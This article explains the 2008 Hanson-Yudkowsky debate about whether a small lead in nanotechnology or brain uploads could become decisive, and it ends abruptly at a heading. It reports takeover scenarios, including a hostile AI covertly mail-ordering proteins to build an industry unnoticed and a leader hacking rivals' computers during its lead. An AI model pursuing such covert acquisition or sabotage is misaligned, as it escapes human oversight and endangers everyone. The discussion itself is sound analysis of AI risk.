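# Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination" and the argument that a small technological lead could become decisive

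## The 2008 debate and the ideas behind the post

"Total Nano Domination" is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on artificial intelligence. He published it on 27 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic errors in human reasoning, during a long public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argues that a small lead in a race to develop a powerful technology matters more once the technology can manufacture its own parts and do its own research. His main example is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things by placing atoms and molecules precisely. Despite the title, he does not forecast that whoever gets nanotechnology first will rule the world, and he spends a good part of the post on reasons why that might not happen.

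In 2008 Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and had spent nine years in computer research. He says he had blogged at Overcoming Bias since November 2006. Yudkowsky, the blog's other main contributor, was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked on how to build an AI with goals that people could safely live with. MIRI later collected the posts in a book. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) includes "Total Nano Domination" as chapter 25, with some of the two men's comments on it.

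In a summary of 18 November, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not to arrive within a century, and that both expected its impact to be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about whether one small project could outrun the rest of the world. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%. Yudkowsky called such an event FOOM, a burst of self-improvement lasting weeks or hours, after which one system could quickly deliver technology that would take people decades. Hanson objected to the idea that this would happen in one place, while most critics, Yudkowsky noted, objected to the speed. Hanson thought the next big economic transition might bring an economy that doubled every week to every month, but he expected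 many parties to share in that growth.

Yudkowsky's post falls a little before the middle of the exchange. Hanson replied the same day with "Dreams of Autarky", about the habit of imagining self-sufficient technologies, and two days later with "Total Tech Wars", about the danger of treating a new technology as a war. In a comment on the post, he wrote that Yudkowsky finally seemed to be laying out the heart of his argument. Yudkowsky answered that nanotechnology was a simpler and less worrying case than AI. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a later in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and an exchange of posts in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. The writer Richard Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson still thinks it highly unlikely that a fast takeoff ends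 the world.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began the debate on 12 November with a business plan. People use some tools to improve others, and sometimes tools improve each other in a circle. For example, a better lathe makes a better drill, which makes a better lathe. When the circle is short and each tool greatly improves the next, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. Hanson called these episodes storms. Most die out, and he counted at most three in human history that were strong enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

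Hanson then asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists. A firm called UberTool says it has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more and more productive, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

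The next day Hanson named Douglas Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying. Engelbart, best known as the inventor of the computer mouse, proposed in a 1962 paper that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. He then led a team that built many of them, and in 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson thought that if better tools for making tools could ever carry a small group past everyone else, it should have been this group, because it was working with the most powerful invention of the century and had understood very early what it was good for.

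Engelbart's team did not pull ahead of everyone else. Most of its funding ended in the early 1970s, and its members went their separate ways. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. He thought a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools. He asked those who feared that a small AI team might take over the world why that scenario was reasonable if UberTool was not.

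Engelbart's career is a single, imperfect test of whether a team with far better tools becomes far better at making tools, and Hanson saw no sign that Engelbart's team had. It doesn't test UberTool's secrecy, because Engelbart showed his inventions to the world and, as Hanson granted, never set out to take over anything.

Yudkowsky accepted the outcome but explained it differently. On 26 November, the day before "Total Nano Domination", he argued that Engelbart had misjudged where the work of thinking gets done. Cutting and pasting is much easier than retyping a page, but most of the work of writing is finding good sentences and arguments, which is done by parts of the brain that a word processor doesn't help. In Yudkowsky's invented example, Engelbart overestimates tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into using the typewriter, so the 20% improvement he expects turns out to be 2%.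 Engelbart's tools greatly speed up typing but hardly speed up the thinking needed to invent the next tool.

Hanson had already objected to this sort of arithmetic, asking whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the equipment of 1950. Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant because he was counting only improvements that people could reinvest in making still better tools. That distinction is fair and important for what follows, but it is also convenient for him, because the reinvestable part of productivity is much harder to observe than the total. He offered no measurement of that part, and he admitted that he was "reading heavily between the lines" of a single paper by Engelbart.

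His other reason was that a small group produces very little of the progress it depends on. Suppose a firm produces 1% of the advances it uses and buys or copies the rest. If it makes its own research 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%, because the other 99% still arrives from outside at the usual pace. Engelbart could write better software, but he depended on other companies for his hardware and electricity, and nothing he invented for his own team improved either.

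### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky expressed all this with a number from nuclear physics. On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues tested a pile of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and some split other uranium atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

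Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the pile's fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers. With the fifty-seventh in place and the control rod far enough out, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the twenty-eight minutes that Fermi let the pile run. At a k of 0.9994, the intensity would have levelled off. Yudkowsky liked the example because such a small change in the cause changes the behaviour so much.

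Carried over to technology, k is the average amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes. Take a group whose new tools make it 10% more productive, and let k be 0.5. The first gain leads to another of 5%, that one to 2.5%, and so on:

10% + 5% + 2.5% + 1.25% + … = 10% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20%

The group ends up 20% ahead of where it started and stops there. (The percentages are simply added here. Compounding them would raise the total a little but leave the threshold unchanged.) For any k below 1, a first gain of g adds up to g ÷ (1 − k), so a k of 0.9 would turn the same 10% into 100%, which is large but finite. At a k of 1.1, the gains grow each round, from 10% to 11% to 12.1% and so on, and total about 159% after ten rounds. Such a process does not stop by itself, although it may run out of materials or things to improve.

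Yudkowsky's own example was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. In his simplified version, which has a k of 0.2, the compiler becomes 20% faster, then 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. He also put k for Engelbart's tools at "way less than 1", but he thought humanity's knowledge had long built on itself with k above 1. FOOM requires k above 1 inside a single group, so it matters a great deal how many of the processes behind its progress the group carries out itself.

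Yudkowsky said himself that the metaphor is loose, because improvements are not all alike in the way neutrons are. A programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so k may not stay constant as the work goes on. Yudkowsky gave the example of EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules, and it became champion at a war game called Traveller. Then its improvements stopped leading to enough new ones, and Lenat could not push it any further.

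Yudkowsky suggested that economists left it to others to explain where discoveries come from. He took this back after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain innovation from within the economy. He still gave no measured value of k for any real technology in the posts leading up to "Total Nano Domination". He used k there to ask whether a chain of improvements will die out.

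### What the post assumes, and its outline

Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal, which he described in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and later in the more technical *Nanosystems*. Its central device is the nanofactory, which Hanson said was popularly pictured as a fridge-sized appliance that takes a few "toner cartridges" of raw material and makes anything a design program can describe. A nanofactory that could make all its own parts would be a replicator, a machine that copies itself. Yudkowsky chose this technology over, say, car manufacturing because atoms are identical spare parts available everywhere, and because a factory that can make solar cells can supply its own power. Hanson pointed out that besides control over atoms, the factory would need fully automatic production, with quality control, waste management and error recovery in one device. He thought this required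 far more advanced AI than existed at the time. Nobody had built anything of the kind in 2008, and Yudkowsky himself described laboratories that each worked on a small part of the problem and depended on the outside world for their equipment.

An upload, which the debaters also call an "em", is a working emulation of a human brain on a computer. Hanson explained on The Jim Rutt Show that making one would mean scanning a particular person's brain and building a computer model that acts as the original would in the same situation. With artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, the model could talk and hold a job. In 2008 he guessed that emulation would take two to six decades and would come before hand-coded AI. Uploads matter to an argument about races because an upload of a researcher can do research and can think as fast as its hardware allows. On slow computers it might run at a hundredth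 of human speed and give its owners no special advantage. Yudkowsky supposed that the first uploads might run ten thousand times faster than people on the computers that nanofactories could build.

Yudkowsky begins by noting that people have long used computers to improve computers, yet no individual, group or country has ever turned a lead in computing into lasting dominance. He then asks whether nanotechnology would go the same way. He allows that it might spread gradually through many countries, mainly because designing and debugging things would remain hard even after making them had become easy. Uploads, he argues, would make the race less stable, since whoever had them first could use them to speed up research, and a lead of a day or even fifty minutes might grow. His central claim is that "as optimizers become more self-swallowing, races between them are more unstable." An optimizer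 here is anything that searches for better designs, and it becomes self-swallowing as it takes over its own manufacturing or research, so that its improvements feed back into it. Yudkowsky says of the upload scenario, "I don't really believe in any of this". He expected instead that someone would use the enormous new computers to produce, by brute force, an AI with no regard for human values, and that the world would end shortly afterward.

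## Whether a self-copying factory could outgrow the world economy

As Yudkowsky (2008) explained in *Engelbart*, a firm that creates only 1% of the progress it uses gains almost nothing from making its own research 50% more productive. By the same arithmetic, a firm that created half of the progress it used would gain 25%, and one that created all of it would gain the full 50%. A group trying to outgrow the rest of the world therefore has to create as much as possible of the progress it uses.

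A nanofactory could gather its own atoms and energy, so it would need few suppliers. Yudkowsky cared about suppliers because a group that keeps its inventions secret can't use them to improve anything it buys. If the group makes its own parts and power, each improvement can lead to others within the group.

But this step has a gap, because the 1% in Yudkowsky's example is a share of technological progress, while a nanofactory replaces suppliers of goods. Its owners could build anything they had a design for, but they would still get most of their designs from other people. Yudkowsky thought the takeover of research would come later, with uploads.

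To show how much the supply chain matters by itself, Yudkowsky imagined someone in 1950 receiving a modern computer full of software, but no record of later science or history. He guessed that even the Soviet Union couldn't use it to take over the world, because the computing industry relies on chip factories. Someone who received a future nanofactory, along with designs for fusion generators and surveillance bacteria, might succeed. The comparison slightly favors the nanofactory, because only the nanofactory comes with plans for things worth making. Yudkowsky added that he was not predicting that a nanofactory would come with such designs.

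### Hanson's case for trade

Hanson answered with extracts from an older essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999). Autarky is economic self-sufficiency, and the essay argued that futurists habitually overestimate how much of it new technologies will have. His examples included space colonies, nanofactories and a small group whose inventions let it take over everything. He suspected that people still picture their future home as something like the small tribes in which humans evolved, which made nearly everything they used. This might explain why people expect new technologies to be self-sufficient, but it doesn't show that this expectation is wrong.

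Hanson's economic argument is stronger. Companies ship parts around the world at seemingly extravagant cost because each place gets so much better at its own specialty. Specialists who work near one another also improve faster, and in the past small isolated regions grew more slowly than large connected ones. This bears directly on Yudkowsky's premise, which is about rates of improvement. A group that cuts itself off gains control over its inputs but loses its former suppliers' inventions. Hanson wrote that no technology had yet allowed a small group to produce all the progress it needed and take over the world as a result.

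Hanson granted that self-sufficient machines are physically possible but doubted that people would choose them. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica than in space, and hardly anyone wants one there either. This is a good prediction about customers but a weaker one about governments, because a state that wanted a military advantage might accept an expensive, inefficient factory if it needed no foreign suppliers. Hanson noted in 2008 that politics sometimes favours local production for this reason. But the state would still have to outgrow rivals that had equally good machines and traded with one another.

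Hanson also thought people expected too much from control over atoms. In his figures, about 15% of GDP went to manufacturing, and only about 5% to the physical capital that manufacturers use, such as machines. Nanotechnology alone could make that 5% cheap, but making the rest cheap would take full automation, which he thought was still out of reach. These shares are a poor guide to military power, because a state with a thousand times as many factories could do things that buyers don't pay for today. But they do show how heavily Yudkowsky's premise depends on automation.

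In a comment, Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably not arrive all at once. Automating one step of a process brings little benefit while people still run other steps, because the process can't go at full speed until every step is automated. But the incentive to automate grows with the number of operations. A computer chip couldn't work if each transistor needed a person to watch it, so engineers do whatever it takes to make transistors reliable. A nanofactory would also perform a huge number of operations, in a closed system with nobody inside. Yudkowsky still found it "extremely plausible" that automation would increase by degrees, as it had in DNA sequencing, with human operators supervising larger and larger systems until, in some cases, no operators were left.

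If he was right about that, many groups would have partly automated factories before anyone had a complete one. Hanson accepted the forecast and asked why automated production should also be local. Each group could automate one part of the work and ship its products to the others. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to computers. Special-purpose chips do many tasks much faster than general ones, and sending data costs almost nothing, yet a typical computer in 2008 did its own work on a general-purpose processor and a graphics chip. He admitted that this "proves nothing", and the example is weaker now because people send much of their heaviest computing, including most of what they ask of AI models, to distant data centres full of specialized chips. Hanson replied at the time that nobody really knew whether future conditions would make manufacturing more or less local.

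A few days later, in "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson looked at what determines where people make things. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on big machines. They overlooked the trouble of administering shared machines, and personal computers became the norm instead. Hanson thought futurists had overgeneralized from this and concluded that everything must become personal and local.

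Hanson pointed out that for bulk materials, a plant's output rises roughly with its volume, while the cost of its machinery rises with its surface area. Cost therefore grows as the two-thirds power of output, so a plant with eight times the output costs only about four times as much. But small local plants save on transport, offer more variety and can more easily avoid regulation. Hanson warned against confident predictions based on one or two of these factors. He also observed that producers often don't know how they achieve their quality, which makes their work hard to automate.

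Yudkowsky did not object to most of this. He suggested that "nanoblocks", which would rearrange themselves on demand, could meet many needs on the spot, so that production would become more local and design more global. That supports Hanson's argument more than his own, since a group that takes its designs from the whole world can't make most of its improvements in private.

Hanson then remarked that the less manufacturing is done locally, the harder it would be for a hostile AI to build what it needs unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that a clever AI could order a few proteins by mail without raising an alarm, and that ribosomes, the protein-making machinery of cells, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson answered that this assumed extreme intelligence, since a week-old machine would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

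### What a week's lead is worth

In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* (2007), Hanson added assumptions one at a time, from mild to radical. First, manufacturers learn to put some atoms where they want them. General-purpose plants then displace specialized ones, move into or near people's homes, and become so cheap that they mostly stand idle. Finally, a plant can copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson accepted that the first commercial or military power to reach this last step could gain a large, sudden and destabilizing cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on what production had cost just before, and its suddenness on the copying time, the leader's head start and whether anyone had designs that could exploit the cheaper production.

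Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups working on replicators, one of which succeeds a week before the others. Let each group start with the same amount of machinery, M, and double it every T days. After t days the leader has M × 2^(t/T). A rival that started L days later has M × 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives

leader ÷ rival = 2^(L/T)

The ratio stays the same as long as both keep growing at this rate, so it depends only on how the lead compares with the doubling time. For a lead of seven days:

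| Doubling time | Leader's machinery compared with one rival's | Leader's share of all machinery, with 99 such rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 128 times | 56% |
| 7 days | 2 times | 2% |
| 30 days | 1.18 times | 1.2% |

A one-week lead hardly matters if the doubling time is thirty days. If the doubling time is one day, the lead gives an enormous advantage over any single rival, but only a small majority over all ninety-nine rivals combined. The rivals would have to cooperate to benefit from that narrower margin.

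The ratio also leaves out size. A group that starts with one kilogram of machinery and doubles it daily has only 128 kilograms when its rivals start a week later. It needs thirty days to reach about a million tonnes, and its rivals have replicators too for the last 23 of them. The machines must copy themselves much faster than once a day for a week's lead to be enough to overrun the world before anyone else has begun.

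### Where the two days come from

Yudkowsky cited Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, for the claim that some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days. Yudkowsky thought even this rested on overly conservative assumptions. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) had calculated how fast runaway replicators could consume the living world, and whether anyone would notice in time.

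The two-day figure matches Freitas's case of "gray dust", an airborne replicator about half a micrometre across. It would run on sunlight and build itself almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, which Freitas considered very difficult but theoretically possible. With a copying time of 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes, a single machine could multiply into enough dust to blot out the sun in 2.0 days. Freitas expected instruments to detect the dimming when the dust reached 1% of that amount, only about three and a half hours before it blotted out the sun.

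Freitas got this figure by assuming that each part of a new machine would start work as soon as it was ready. He thought finishing the whole machine first would usually be more practical, and his formula then gives about 2.9 days. He also left out the dust's travel time. At a typical wind speed of 10 metres per second, he estimated that replicators would take about 30 days to cover the Earth from a single site, 3 days from a hundred evenly spaced sites and 6 hours from ten thousand. An attacker who wanted to finish in two days would therefore have to plant replicators around the world beforehand. Unlike a nanofactory, gray dust couldn't build the weapons or surveillance systems that its owner would need to govern, and it could darken the owner's farms along with everyone else's.

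Heat limits how fast replicators could consume living things. Freitas estimated that the smallest such replicator would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in about 100 seconds, so in theory its descendants could consume the biosphere in about 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. But he assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules of heat. Consuming the biosphere would therefore take about 20 months if the planet warmed by only about 4°C, near the threshold for immediate detection, and still about 7 months if the average surface temperature rose to 27°C. A process a thousand times more efficient would largely remove this limit, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

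Peter McCluskey, who had commented on Hanson's essay, objected that the replicators could cut up just enough of the biomass to disable it and leave most of the conversion, which produces the heat, for later. This seems right, and it makes the 20 months much less reassuring.

The heat limit matters more to a group that wants to build things. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the project that doubles daily and reaches a million tonnes after a month would need an average of about 580 gigawatts during the last day. With the sunlight and efficiency that Freitas assumes for replicators living on rock, solar cells average 40 watts per square metre, so the project would need about 14,500 square kilometres of them, roughly the area of Connecticut. It could generate its own power this way, but it would have trouble keeping the solar cells secret.

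Freitas was optimistic about defence. He recommended satellites that watch for unexplained hot spots, and he calculated that non-replicating machines carrying fine nets could sweep the dust from the whole atmosphere in about a day. But he assumed that the defenders would have nanotechnology as sophisticated as the attackers'. In Yudkowsky's example, the defenders are a week behind, so they would not have these machines when the dust began to spread.

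### Designs, missing parts and missiles

Yudkowsky almost immediately took back the claim about a week's lead. To govern, the owner of replicators would also need fusion weapons, surveillance bacteria or something similar, all of which would take a great deal of engineering. He wrote that a week might be nowhere near enough unless other people had already published complete, tested plans for such weapons.

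Hanson had replied to a bolder version of the takeover story years earlier, in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999). Someone thought that even crude nanotechnology could conquer most countries if it could slip past their security and set off small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson thought this person vastly underestimated the problem, which he compared to the one that the cartoon mice Pinky and the Brain fail to solve in every episode.

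Yudkowsky thought Drexler's *Nanosystems* was properly cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, but making computers do what people want still takes millions of programmers. A nanofactory would let engineers build and test prototypes much faster, but they would still have to work out why prototypes failed.

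Replication would probably come by degrees as well. A machine might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. Engineers call this degree of self-sufficiency "closure". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, explains that a machine with low closure in some important respect can't copy itself without outside help, and that designers may leave out a function on purpose to make the machine safer. Yudkowsky expected that by the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from raw materials in the environment, many others would have machines that could do so from prepared feedstock.

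The missing chip offers less protection when the factory's owners can buy chips in advance. If each new factory needs one bought chip and ten chips arrive a day, the owners can add only ten factories a day, however fast the factories work. But with a million chips in a warehouse, they could start with one factory and double the number about twenty times before they needed the supplier again.

Rival countries would also keep their nuclear missiles, which would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was less sure that deterrence would hold while countries waited for more advanced nanotechnology. He asked what would happen if American intelligence expected Russia to have replicators within a year, and Russia expected the same of the United States. He had no answer, but he conceded that the Victorians might have asked such questions about nuclear weapons, and the world economy had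 survived nuclear weapons. In a later comment he guessed that one party could come to dominate nanotechnology if everyone kept their advances secret, but that sharing them would prevent this. Much then depends on whether the groups would trade, as Hanson had been asking.

Nobody is yet close to building a nanofactory. Some of the most relevant recent progress comes from CBN Nano Technologies, where Freitas is one of many coauthors. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, introduced a method in which molecules standing on a surface act as tools on a silicon chip above them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used it at four degrees above absolute zero to arrange eighteen carbon atoms in an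 X, two at a time. The steps in a separate four-step sequence each succeeded in 84% to 97% of attempts. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used an improved tool to remove silicon atoms in all 163 attempts, and made structures by removing about ten in a row. By comparison, Freitas's smallest replicator would have 70 million atoms and two arms, each performing about a million operations a second. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which set out to design and build a working nanofactory, says the first comprehensive account of a possible route to one appeared in 2025. Critics of stories in which an AI uses nanotechnology to replace the world's chip factories ask, much as Hanson did, for evidence that any intelligence could skip the slow experiments and long supply chains that chips require today.

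## Why small leads matter more when research runs at computer speed

In the second half of the post, Yudkowsky supposes that nanotechnology has arrived gradually and many countries have it. They trade designs in a global economy where no state does more than a fraction of the engineering. States and private groups are racing to make uploads, sharing some results and hiding others, and one state succeeds a day before the rest. Its uploads still have defects but can do research on uploading, while the rivals' uploads have seizures and memory faults and can't contribute.

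Nanocomputers run these uploads at 10,000 times human speed, so a one-day lead gives them about 27 years of thought. Yudkowsky imagined them using the time to improve themselves. In the first hour, a little over a year to them, they might raise their speed to 100,000 times human. In the second hour, more than eleven years to them, they might reach a million times human speed and start work on their own intelligence. Even if they got no faster after that, the remaining 22 hours would give them about 2,500 years.

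Hanson asked whether this meant the leading team could build enough hardware within the day to run more uploads than all the other teams together. Yudkowsky answered that production wasn't the point. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would be enough for uploads to outnumber a group of human researchers. This part of his argument therefore assumes that fast computers already exist, but not that factories can copy themselves quickly.

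In a separate scenario, the lead is only fifty minutes. The competing states already run uploads at 10,000 times human speed, and one state finds a way to make its own think 50% faster. Fifty minutes is about 0.95 years to the rivals' uploads and 1.43 years to the leader's, so the leader gains almost half a year. Yudkowsky supposed that the leader's uploads use this time to find two more 50% improvements, which make them about 3.4 times as fast as at the start (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). When the rivals discover the original improvement, the leader is still 2.25 times as fast as they are. But Yudkowsky simply assumed the two further improvements. Without them, the leader has gained almost half a year of research, and its rivals soon match its speed.

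In the replicator race, a lead of a given length always gave the leader the same ratio over its rival, because every doubling took the same time. When research speeds up the researchers, each gain can shorten the wait for the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a simple model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. In the model, computers first take two years to double in speed. Because they do the research themselves, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. We can add a rival that follows the same path six months behind. After three and a half years the leader has completed three doublings and the rival two, so the leader is twice as fast. Three months later the leader is four times as fast, and about six weeks after that it is eight times as fast, although its lead is still six months.

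Taken literally, the model gives infinite speed after four years. Ord thinks nothing like this will happen, because each trip round the loop takes time, for example to train a new AI system, and that time probably can't shrink to zero. If the doubling time stops falling at three months, a six-month lead equals two doublings, so the ratio settles at four, by the same formula as for replicators. The ratio could keep rising only if each trip brought a larger improvement than the last, which Ord considers possible.

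### How much of research is thinking

A reader of the post asked how much research time people spend thinking and how much they spend waiting for computers and experiments. He wondered whether faster uploads would get results from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, any sooner. If a share w of research time can't be shortened, and uploads do the rest s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

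1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

With s at 10,000, even a small w makes a great difference:

| Research time that can't be shortened | Overall speed-up | Fifty-minute lead, in ordinary research time | One-day lead, in ordinary research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times | 347 days | 27 years |
| 1% | 99 times | 3.4 days | 99 days |
| 10% | 10 times | 8.3 hours | 10 days |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 2.8 hours | 3.3 days |

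The effect on later improvements is worse still. If 1% of the original research time can't be shortened, almost all the remaining time is spent waiting, and making the uploads think 50% faster speeds up research by only 0.3%. In Yudkowsky's terms, k is then far below 1 and the chain of improvements dies out. His fifty-minute scenario works only if the uploads can speed up their experiments too.

Experiments in uploading research could perhaps run at computer speed, because an experiment on an upload is a computer program. Watching an altered mind for a month to see if its memory fails would take about four minutes. Yudkowsky chose an example that favours his argument, though. A new weapon may still need physical tests, so the uploads might improve themselves long before they could give their owners a military advantage.

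The formula also assumes that thinking can't replace experiments, but a good researcher may need fewer of them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use a model in which thinking can partly make up for a shortage of equipment and physical labour. They take the share of research spending that goes to wages and other labour costs, about 70%, as a rough measure of how much thinking contributes. In their model, 10,000 times as much thinking with the same equipment gives 10,000^0.7, or about 630, times as much research effort, before any allowance for duplicated work or for ideas becoming harder to find. The table gives 3.3 for a similar split.

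Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this for AI research, using data on four companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. Above 1, more thinking can make up for scarce computing power, and at 0 it can't help at all. One model gave 2.58. Another, based on how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gave a result indistinguishable from zero. The data aren't enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training every year.

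Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading AI model can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues don't know how far that can go.

### Slow computers and upper limits

As Yudkowsky noted, slow computers would prevent this scenario. If uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead would give them only about 14 minutes of thought. Rivals would have their own uploads long before any uploads could outpace human researchers. The exception would be if a small group found a spectacular way to increase intelligence itself.

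Hanson also thought the order of inventions mattered. If scientists learn to scan and model brains while computers are still expensive, uploads will replace human workers gradually as computing gets cheaper. But if one group makes the last breakthrough in modelling when running an upload already costs far less than a human wage, that group could become enormously rich.

Another reader objected that intelligence may have an upper limit, in which case a group with a thirty-minute lead would merely reach it thirty minutes before everyone else. A later commenter replied that the leader could spend those thirty minutes breaking into its rivals' computers, and that even rivals with backups would lose time restoring their machines. The attack would have to work within half an hour and leave the rivals unable to retaliate. Still, a limit doesn't make the situation safe, because a leader who knows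 its advantage will soon disappear has a reason to use it at once.

### What "less stable" means

In 2008, a laboratory that announced a 50% better battery did not yet have a product. Someone still had to build a factory, and many such inventions turned out to be too expensive or too difficult to make. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine the same announcement in a world of nanofactories, where the head of a defence agency has five minutes before every rival weapon contains the new battery. If uploads can also use better hardware to speed up research, the laboratory result might decide who dominates the world.

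He concluded that such a world would be less stable than ours and would need "additional centripetal forces" to become equally stable. Trade could be one such force. If all groups share everything, they stay level, and if most of a group's progress comes from outside, its own 50% gain leads to little further progress. But sharing requires trust, because a partner that secretly kept a way of running uploads ten times faster could be far ahead by the end of the day.

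Yudkowsky's thesis is about how much a small difference between rivals can grow. Whether the rivals would fight over it is a separate question, and the answer depends as much on their expectations as on their technology.

### Striking before a rival succeeds

Yudkowsky worries about the United States and Russia each expecting the other to have replicators within a year. A government that expects its nuclear deterrent to be useless next year may prefer to fight while its missiles still work, even if neither country ever builds replicators.

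*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, develops the same idea with a hypothetical case of two countries, one of them permanently behind in AI. The lagging country can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. Attacking is worse for it than waiting if AI improves gradually, but waiting may be worse than a war if AI could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage. A country that believes it has time to respond is therefore less likely to strike first.

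Pruet and colleagues give an example from nuclear deterrence. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. These submarines are meant to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, which they can't do if the enemy knows where they are.

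*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the standoff, a first strike has probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and D is the harm from the war that follows if it doesn't. Leaving aside the fixed loss from acting, a strike makes sense only if victory is worth more than (1 − π)D ÷ π. With an even chance of success, victory must be worth more than D, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. In the model's AGI race, D drops out because the loser can't retaliate. But this result depends on the assumption that the winner immediately dominates in every domain. In reality, a loser with nuclear missiles could retaliate until they were disabled.

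In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state tries to dominate the world through AI, others will sabotage the project, and that the threat of sabotage will discourage states from trying. They hope this could keep the peace, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Sabotage could start with spying and secret tampering and escalate to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. To prevent a wider war, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

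This works only if rivals notice the project in time. They can probably spot an enormous data centre, but a fifty-minute lead could come from an idea that satellites can't detect. Pruet and colleagues warn that AI might make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing visible from outside. If leads can become decisive that quickly, rivals have to sabotage the project early, when they know least about whether the danger is real.

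Hendrycks and colleagues give mixed historical examples. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither attack took place. The Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged uranium enrichment in Iran, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop research that looks harmless. They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. However, they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed. Chan and colleagues also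 warn that rivals could be more likely to attack first if they think a modest military lead might become decisive.

### Hanson's "Total Tech Wars"

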